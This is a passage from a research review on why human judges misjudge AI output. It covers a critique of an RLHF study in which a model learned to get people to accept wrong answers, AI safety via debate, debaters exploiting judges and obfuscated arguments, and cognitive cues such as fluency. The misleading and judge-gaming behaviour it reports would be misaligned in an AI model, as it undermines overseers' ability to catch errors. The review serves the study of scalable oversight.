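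In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but put both faults back. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as training went on. This doesn't fit their statement that the two faults were entirely responsible for the original pattern in training. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. The prompts told the model that a separate check would flag quotations that weren't in the story, which would have discouraged one of the original model's tricks.

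The difference between the two runs is still good evidence that the missing text mattered a great deal, since the same model learned to answer correctly with the full passage but learned very little without it.

The programming setup had milder faults. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. They did not retrain a model on this task. In the version of their critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

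### The reply from Wen's side

The LessWrong version, from December 2025, includes a reply from the original paper's authors. They say they built flaws into the rewards on purpose because the work was a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a problem in order to study it. They say they did not intend the model to mislead people, and that they never told it to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They accept that intention is a matter of degree but stand by the word "unintended".

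They also defend the setup as realistic, arguing that raters with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that never sees the article is a fair imitation of them. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford the computing power that leading laboratories use.

The argument about raters is somewhat convincing, but the reward model was at a greater disadvantage than the people it stood for. Wen's own judges had the passage for three minutes, and the raters in the earlier debate experiment had help such as a tool that verified quotations. The argument also doesn't explain why the model being trained should see only a tenth of the passage. A company might cut texts to save money, but it would have little reason to keep training a model on questions the model couldn't answer.

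One LessWrong commenter objected that the paper had not been presented as a model-organism study, that it had contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with other researchers' deliberately flawed rewards, and that later papers had cited it as a natural example of a misaligned model. This criticism seems fair. Chandna and colleagues also say that the paper never mentions the missing information, which is nearly right. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage for the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

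### What is left of the result

The critics reran only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They didn't repeat any of the human judging, and nothing they found suggests that Wen's judges were careless or that the answer key was wrong. Those judges had the passage or a working program in front of them, and they accepted wrong answers far more often after the model's training than before. The experiment remains good evidence that a model can learn to get people to accept its errors.

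The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. In the question-answering setups, the model usually couldn't be both persuasive and correct, which is when training on approval should do the most harm. Real models do face questions they can't answer and raters who can't check, so the result may apply there, but 86% to 88% is an unrealistically high share of such cases. Training on true correctness did raise the model's accuracy. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn some better answers, which counts slightly against the critics.

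The critique weakens the programming result least, but in that experiment the researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which they picked to imitate hurried judges. They did not use a reward model trained on human choices. The result therefore shows what happens when a developer rewards programs for passing a weak check.

The rerun also leaves open whether the corrected training makes the remaining errors more persuasive. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers from the critics' model before training and 70.2% afterwards, as they did with Wen's. Accepted errors would still fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%, because the model makes fewer mistakes. People would benefit overall but be much worse at noticing when the model was wrong.

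Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products, though with feedback from users rather than paid raters, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment shows little about how often standard training leads a model to act on that incentive, and that its reported effects are probably much too large.

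### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train a current model and give both it and the reward model all the material they need. The reward model would learn from paid raters working under a developer's usual conditions. New judges would then look for errors in answers from before and after training, as Wen's judges did. Comparing the trained model with a second copy, trained for just as long on true correctness, would show how much of any change came from rewarding approval. The researchers could also withhold information from the model on a known share of questions to measure the effect of the original experiment's accidental fault.

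A replication would need far more answers than the original experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 55%, researchers would need about 390 wrong answers from each version of the model. More accurate models make fewer errors, so collecting that many takes more questions. If the trained model were right 72% of the time, it would take about 1,400 questions, compared with Wen's 250 per task.

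The closest later experiments use AI systems instead of human judges. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on a simulated customer's approval increased all four kinds of misleading language they measured, including paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model against an AI judge, then compared the model's final answers with an answer key that neither had seen. Training made the model's errors more convincing, but its answers were no more correct. The paper argues that in most reasoning tasks, checking an answer is harder than recognising a plausible one, so a judge without the key will accept some wrong answers, and training rewards the model for finding them. This explanation does not depend on missing text.

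A panel of three AI judges from different model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers that the model had learned to get past its original judge, even though the panel accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Training the model against the whole panel didn't help. This supports the mechanism Wen and colleagues proposed, but AI judges may miss different errors from those people miss.

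## Human judges of AI debates

In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, nobody pointed out the mistakes in wrong answers to the judges. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to point them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a system each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. Training rewards each copy only for winning the judge's verdict, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

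### Why honesty might win

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to understand the passport problem once a debater raises it, without having to think of it first.

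A mathematical example suggests how little a judge might have to check. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and must also give the number in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, and the process repeats. After 20 splits, the two disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that one number is prime.

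In general, a debate with one statement from each side tests whether

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the first debater wins. The formula means that the first debater has some statement x that wins whatever reply y the opponent makes. Longer debates add more of these alternating steps. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and enough turns, a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

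The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always gets the last, simple question right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people might get it wrong. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and an honest debater may have no reply that changes their minds. The theory suggests that debate works once judges are good enough, but only experiments can show whether people are good enough.

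### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Judges can make many mistakes without ruining the method, as long as the mistakes are random. If each judge independently picks the honest side 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges will pick it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if a shared misconception lowers each judge's rate to 40%, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, and it picks the honest side about 25% of the time with 11 judges and 2% with 101.

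The same applies to training, as it does with raters' choices in RLHF. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a debater who exploits a systematic mistake wins more often. Debaters also influence which questions the judge has to answer. Judges who are wrong about one question in a thousand would do little harm if the questions came up at random, but if a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards those questions, the judges would be wrong every time.

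Irving and colleagues saw a small version of this with a computer program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them. The program's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to the dark gap that rules out an 8.

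*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same pattern when AI systems do safety research. It argues that training pressure will leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In two 2022 experiments, human judges answered difficult questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with the arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments and still found no benefit.

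*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. The debaters, who were mostly people, could read the story, but the judges could not. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. The adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, without the judge knowing when. Judges were more accurate with debate, although debates between AI systems did not yet help. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

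In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about science-fiction stories. To make each statement persuasive, they kept the best of 16 drafts. The debates lasted three rounds and ran to at most 900 words. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how much the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.

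The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. People who had the full stories had earlier scored 89% on a less strictly filtered set of these questions. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

When a debater in this experiment quoted the story, software checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified or not, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without such a tool, the dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Even with the tool, judges sometimes chose the wrong answer, most often because the honest debater had picked weak quotations.

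Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test the effect of making the AI systems more persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging, but the study made the systems more persuasive by choosing the best of several drafts, which puts much less pressure on a judge's weaknesses than training does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which training debaters against an AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

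### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to hold firm views than on an unfamiliar science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides of the claim in 448 sessions and only one side in another 448. It cited sources that the researchers had given it, and the judges could ask questions.

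Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). People with mainstream views benefited most from hearing two sides. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and for them the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

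Carro and colleagues used newer debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the main comparison, each judge answered one question, read a debate or a conversation with a single adviser, and answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

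The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. The percentages imply only about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so chance could explain why 57.6% is higher than both 50% and the other group's 48.8%. The debate group had also started unusually low, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% if some judges had simply guessed again the second time.

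| Study | What supported the arguments | Judges alone | With one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | quotations checked by software | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | cited sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | no supplied sources | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser in all three studies, and they did best where they could trust the evidence. That fits Khan and colleagues' warning about invented stories, but the studies also differ in their subjects, debaters and judges. Only Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges.

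Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right, unlike in many of the experiments with AI faces. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, counting only verdicts that judges were at least 75% sure of raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, in a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups.

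Carro and colleagues also combined these people's verdicts by majority vote. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, barely more often than the individuals in the pool. Votes weighted by confidence did slightly better, at 65.3%. Such a small gain would be expected if people made many of the same mistakes, but the evidence is weak because there were only about 72 groups.

### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

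The single adviser in these studies must argue for a false answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this design because it weakens the alternative to debate. An ordinary chatbot usually tries to give the right answer, so it should be right more than half the time on questions it can handle.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth, but in only 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have led to the same accuracy as debate, and a more reliable one would have done better. But debate doesn't require a trustworthy adviser, which matters most when nobody knows how often the AI system is right, or when training may have taught the system to mislead.

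In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had succeeded. They found that the judges probably succeeded partly because they knew things the AI systems didn't. That advantage will shrink as AI systems learn more.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

A debater can also try to win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the truthful side's arguments in some debates and the false side's in others, making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or having them keep returning to an early impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, and could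 earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

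The result shows that judges respond to something other than the evidence, but it doesn't show that debate favours falsehood. Both sides could learn the same techniques, and the effects might then largely cancel out. The danger would be a technique that helps liars more than honest debaters, and the pooled result can't show whether any of these techniques did.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second, which is well below chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but they kept the same order in every version of a story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The results would look the same if the stories where it spoke first were easier to solve.

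Only 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate could say which side's arguments were biased. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the bias may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but this too is only a correlation.

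### An honest witness who couldn't object

The three-party Turing test is weak evidence against debate because it didn't test rebuttal. Judges compared two separate conversations and usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human, even though the other witness was an honest person. Neither witness could see or answer what the other wrote, so the person couldn't point out that the model had dodged a question or was overdoing its slang.

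Jones and Bergen did not test a version in which the witnesses could answer each other. That might have helped the judges, but it might not have been enough. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Khan's debaters could settle a disagreement by quoting the story, but a person in a text chat has no comparable proof of being human, and a model can make any accusation the person makes.

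### Arguments too long to check

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested it with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant partway through. The researchers found rules that dealt with these tricks. For example, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit what was said since.

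They found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show where the argument fails.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. The other 99% of the time, the argument looks the same as a sound one. The honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

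Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime with a test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater might still persuade the judge that the test is much easier to check than the other side's claims, but Barnes and Christiano found the false arguments about physics harder to tell from honest ones.

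A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. The debater chooses a claim that would support the conclusion but has about an even chance of being false, argues from it, and then defends it with further claims of the same kind. Honest arguments can become just as long, because the debater has to spell out what an expert sees at a glance. Barnes and Christiano considered it unreasonable to expect judges to be at least 99% sure of individual steps, as some of the honest arguments they worked out would have required.

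Better judges would not solve this problem, because the honest debater can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or strong enough to hold despite a few. They think many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. Carro and colleagues mention a more recent proposal, prover–estimator debate, meant to reduce the problem, but work on it so far is theoretical.

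### Planning for mistakes in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving returned to the judge's mistakes. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob can also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human judge's answers to them with his own. If Alice's case depends on a human mistake, Bob can choose that question and correct the answer. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if some argument for her claim would survive any set of errors of that size.

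Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe. If her only evidence is one engineer's opinion, Bob can overrule that opinion and win, even if the engineer is right. If separate calculations and load tests also support the claim, he may not be able to overrule them all. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones.

This drawback could be very serious. A commenter on the proposal points out that only a tiny share of all possible questions may bear on any particular claim. Bob might then be able to overrule every answer relevant to that claim, and Alice could establish almost nothing. Bob's set is also far too large to write down. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it whether to overrule the judge each time a question comes up, but the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

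A harder problem is deciding which questions to include when measuring how often people are wrong. People may incorrectly answer only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask them very different ones. If nearly all the debaters' questions come from that 1%, people will get nearly all of them wrong, despite their low error rate on ordinary questions. Developers could instead measure the error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these correctly.

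ε is also hard to measure because nobody has an answer key for many of the questions that debate is meant to settle. One suggestion in the discussion below the proposal is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly, but this would base the value on practicality rather than safety. The experiments with human judges can't provide the value either, because they measure how often people are wrong about a whole debate, while the proposal needs the error rate for the small questions at the end of a debate.

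## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases so far, judges couldn't check authenticity or correctness directly, so they relied on how something looked or sounded. The table shows which cues misled them and whether each cue was useless or suggested the wrong answer.

| What people judged | Cue that misled them | Useless or reversed | When the effect vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
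| Who wrote an online profile | Rare word pairs and long words; family topics and length | Rare and long words reversed; family topics and length useless | When nobody had selected the AI profiles for seeming human |
| Which chat partner was human | Slang, typing errors, casual tone | Probably reversed | When the model had no persona prompt |
| Whether a face was real | Good proportions, familiarity | Reversed | With faces from other generators |
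| Who wrote a poem | Clear meaning, enjoyment | Reversed | With some other collections of poems |
| Whether medical advice was right | Fluent, complete-sounding writing | Probably useless | When an expert compared advice about medicines |
| Whether a programming answer was right | Thorough explanations | Probably useless | Programmers preferred human answers overall but still missed errors |
| How promising a research idea was | Ambitious plans, imagined results | Possibly reversed | After researchers had carried out the ideas |
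| Whether an approval-trained model was right | Consistent arguments, programs that passed simple tests | Sensible at first, less reliable after training | Mostly, when training rewarded correct answers |
| Which side of a debate was right | Length, jargon and other rhetoric | Useless | Not tested, but judges did best with verified quotations |

The entries for profiles and faces are the best supported, because researchers measured how each cue related to both the judges' verdicts and the actual origin of the profile or face. Most of the other entries rest on the reasons judges gave or on comparisons between whole texts that differed in many ways.

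Four explanations could each cover several of these cases, and the explanations overlap. For example, a conventional poem is typical and easy to read, so readers may like it and conclude that a person wrote it.

### A preference for the typical

Generators tend to reproduce common patterns, so an imitation can match judges' idea of a typical item better than a genuine one does.

Language models often write more uniformly after training on people's preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that their text varies less, both word by word and in overall shape, than text from the models they started as. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the raters. For 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, they measured how predictable each answer was to a language model without preference training. Raters tended to find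 the more predictable answer more helpful. Because the raters judged correctness themselves, the comparison would miss any tendency to mistake typical answers for correct ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* also shows how RLHF can amplify this preference. Suppose raters' scores include a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability. Adding that bonus to the reward in the formula for the best possible model gives

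$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is now the answer's score without the bonus. If two jokes are equally good, only their original probabilities matter. Without the bonus, a joke that the starting model told twice as often as another would stay twice as common after training. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the joke becomes four times as common.

This explanation fits the online profiles, where judges took unusual word pairs as a sign of AI even though people used them more than AI did. It partly fits the StyleGAN2 faces, which judges found familiar, but the averageness of those faces had no effect on the verdicts. Zhang's data are a different case because the raters were judging helpfulness rather than origin.

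Generators also don't always produce overly typical items. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be more varied than the text it should resemble, depending on the model and the data. A persona prompt can make a model write less like a typical chatbot, so "typical" has to mean close to the judge's idea of a person.

### What is easy to read seems true

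Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the hard-to-read ones true at chance level. In an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, people judged rhymed sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones, according to *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*.

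Repetition has a similar effect, first demonstrated by Hasher and colleagues in the 1970s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for bias from small studies, repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about the same for true and false statements. The most common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process. Ye and colleagues also discuss another explanation, that repetition strengthens links between ideas in memory.

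Judges of AI output usually see each item only once, so the experiments with colour and rhyme are closer to their situation than those with repetition. But research on repetition suggests one reason comparisons might matter. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites a finding that the truth effect is reliable only when people see easy and difficult statements together. Raters who compare two answers side by side are in that position, as were people who read ChatGPT's poems mixed with more obscure human ones.

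Fluency fits the poem results well, since nearly all of ChatGPT's poems rhymed and readers often complained that the human poems made no sense. It also fits the results for medical advice and tweets, which people found easier to understand or judged more quickly when GPT-3 had written them. It fits the chat results less well, because misspellings don't make a partner easier to read. Nobody tested the explanation directly for the poems, the advice or the tweets.

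Ease can also be a sensible cue. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more trust. The cue is less useful when a model can write clearly about things it gets wrong. But Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect reversed. Readers who learn that AI writes smoothly might likewise begin to distrust smooth writing.

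### Longer explanations for the same answers

Researchers have tested one cue, the length of an explanation, by varying it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each model chose an answer before writing explanations of different lengths for it, so a longer explanation did not mean a better answer.

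The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. In these experiments, 179 people each saw 40 questions, each with one explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. The evidence for both differences was strong, with Bayes factors of 25 and over 100. (A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference and no difference, and Steyvers and colleagues count anything above 10 as strong.)

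Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people would have given the right one a higher estimate about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. The data favoured no real difference between the two conditions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They seem to have known too little to judge much more than the wording.

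Length was therefore a useless cue in this experiment, not a reversed one. The longer explanations also contained more detail, so people may have responded to the detail instead of the number of words. Either way, the result does not fit a simple version of the fluency explanation, because a long explanation takes more effort to read. People may have assumed that a model that gave a fuller explanation knew more. The same assumption could explain why ChatGPT's thorough explanations misled the programmers.

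Hosking and colleagues suggested that complex language might make a writer seem intelligent and therefore believable. Difficult wording would then increase trust, whereas it would reduce trust if readers believe text because it is easy to read. An experiment that varied difficulty and detail separately could help distinguish these explanations.

### Expecting machines to be cold and flawless

The persona prompt is the best experimental evidence that judges' expectations matter, because changing only the prompt reversed most verdicts on GPT-4.5. But the persona changed several things at once, including the model's tone and apparent knowledge, so the result doesn't show which expectation mattered most.

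Expectations can also affect how people judge the content of a text. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked about 130 people to rate the reasoning in two essays on the same topic, one by AI and one by a person. At least 90% correctly identified the AI essay. People who rated it higher tended to describe AI writing in general as clear and logical, while those who rated it lower were more likely to think AI reasoned poorly. Both groups thought AI lacked creativity.

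People who preferred the AI essay praised it for citing research, although the AI had made up the references. Some people who preferred the human essay seem to have mistaken smooth writing for good logic. Participants' opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings, but participants gave those opinions after reading the essays, which may have influenced the opinions too. The study used only two essays, so it can't show how people rate AI reasoning in general.

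People don't always expect machines to be flawless. The judges of online profiles, for example, took grammatical errors as a sign of AI. In *TURING* (2026), people tended to link monotony and poor cohesion with AI when explaining their verdicts, but the measured linguistic features of the texts had no robust effect on those verdicts.

This explanation fails for the StyleGAN2 faces, because judges who suspected flawless-looking faces of being artificial were usually right to.

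### Crediting people with what judges like

Judges may also assume that people make better things than machines do, and so attribute the works they enjoy to people. They seem to have done this with the poems and the picture test.

This explanation doesn't fit the faces, since judges were more suspicious of attractive faces. It may help explain why a lively chatbot can seem more human than a bored human partner, but judges in those games didn't report how much they liked each partner.

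*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) found that people don't always prefer human-written text, particularly when they can't clearly identify its source. People may give human writing extra credit only when they recognise it, or the texts that are hardest to identify may be the ones where AI writes as well as people do.

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* argues that the effect of ease on enjoyment depends on what people expect and what they want to find out. A casual reader may therefore enjoy an easy poem that bores an expert. If both assume that people wrote the poems they like and AI wrote the ones they don't, the casual reader will guess that a person wrote this one and the expert will guess that AI did.

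### Were the comparisons fair?

Another explanation is that researchers compared the best AI items with ordinary human ones. This selection explains the whole reversal for the online profiles and probably some of the early lead for the AI research ideas.

The way researchers selected AI faces may partly explain the results with faces. The Decoder reports that Nightingale and Farid picked 400 AI faces from StyleGAN2 and preferred images with largely uniform backgrounds. But this can't explain why only the White faces produced a reversal. Selection also can't explain the results with ChatGPT's poems, which nobody had picked for quality, or with GPT-4.5, whose prompt worked on new judges after the pilot.

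Careless human work is a plausible explanation when people compare quality, as with the doctors' answers and the research ideas. Carelessness may also have hurt the performance of the human partners in the chat games, who were not paid for success.

Poor human answers can't explain why judges accept errors, because the false positive rate depends on how judges treat wrong AI answers, not on which answer they prefer. Careless human writing is also unlikely to explain the poetry results, since the poets included T.S. Eliot and Walt Whitman, but the difficulty of their poems may have made the comparison unfair in another way.

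### How often judges get it backwards

The most useful recent count of results is in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, which covers 30 studies with 3,537 participants, all from 2025 and 2026. Four of the studies contributed two results each, making 34 estimates of accuracy in judging whether something came from a person or an AI:

- Eight estimates were clearly above chance.
- In 25, the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance.
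- One was clearly below chance.

If everyone had been guessing, luck would have put about one of the 34 estimates clearly below chance and about one clearly above. So the review contains no more reversals than guessing would produce, but many more successes. The one low estimate came from a study of social media accounts, which described its participants' performance as essentially at chance.

All three estimates for voices were clearly above chance, compared with three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

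The review probably misses some reversals because it calculates uncertainty as if each person had made only one judgement, which makes its intervals too wide. With 20 judges, accuracy would have to fall below about 28% to count as clearly below chance, and 12 of the 30 studies had 21 judges or fewer. Even Miller's 124 judges, who classified 42.6% of the faces correctly, would have counted as unclear. For the same reason, many of the 25 unclear results don't show that people were guessing.

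Three other studies in the review report low recognition rates for AI items, which alone cannot show a reversal. Language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations, adults recognised fewer than half of a set of AI faces, and people recognised only 29% of images from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. The instructors, for example, took 72% of the machine translations for human work, which would be a reversal only if they accepted fewer than 72% of the human translations. A fourth study describes children aged 6 to 10 as "at or below chance". Even if all four were reversals, the total would be five studies out of 30.

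The search was also limited to a single database, and the author screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records, though the last 100 screened contained no suitable studies. The review covers only studies from 2025 onward, so it leaves out the original studies of profiles, StyleGAN2 faces and ChatGPT's poems.

Broader reviews also find that people's average accuracy is near or slightly above chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 people and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. People were more accurate on real faces than on AI ones, which means they leaned towards calling faces real.

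Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on images, text, audio and video in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. In the preprint version, *As good as chance*, average accuracy is 55.5%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. They also report an odds ratio of 0.64 in the preprint and interpret it as a 39% chance of detecting a fake, "which is worse than chance". They appear to have treated the ratio as ordinary odds, since 0.64 divided by 1.64 is 0.39. But an odds ratio compares two sets of odds, so it doesn't give a detection rate without a baseline. The 39% figure is weak evidence of a general reversal, especially since average accuracy is above 50%.

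Averages can hide reversals that occur only with certain material. *Is this real?* found hyperrealism with still images, but people were better at recognising AI-made videos. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025), 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China were right less than half the time about images and slightly more often about text and audio. The researchers preregistered their methods, so they are less likely to have found the image result by trying different analyses.

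Journals may still prefer surprising results. Ye and colleagues cite a review in which 96% of studies on repetition and belief reported statistically significant findings, a suspiciously high share. A similar preference could inflate the evidence for small reversals, such as the one with Czech poems. But it is a poor explanation for the StyleGAN2 and GPT-4.5 results, which were large and recurred with new judges. If journals strongly favoured reversals, the published studies should also contain more of them. By the review's count, about 3% of recent estimates are clear reversals, and even by the generous count, only about one study in six contains a reversal.

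## What makes judges more accurate

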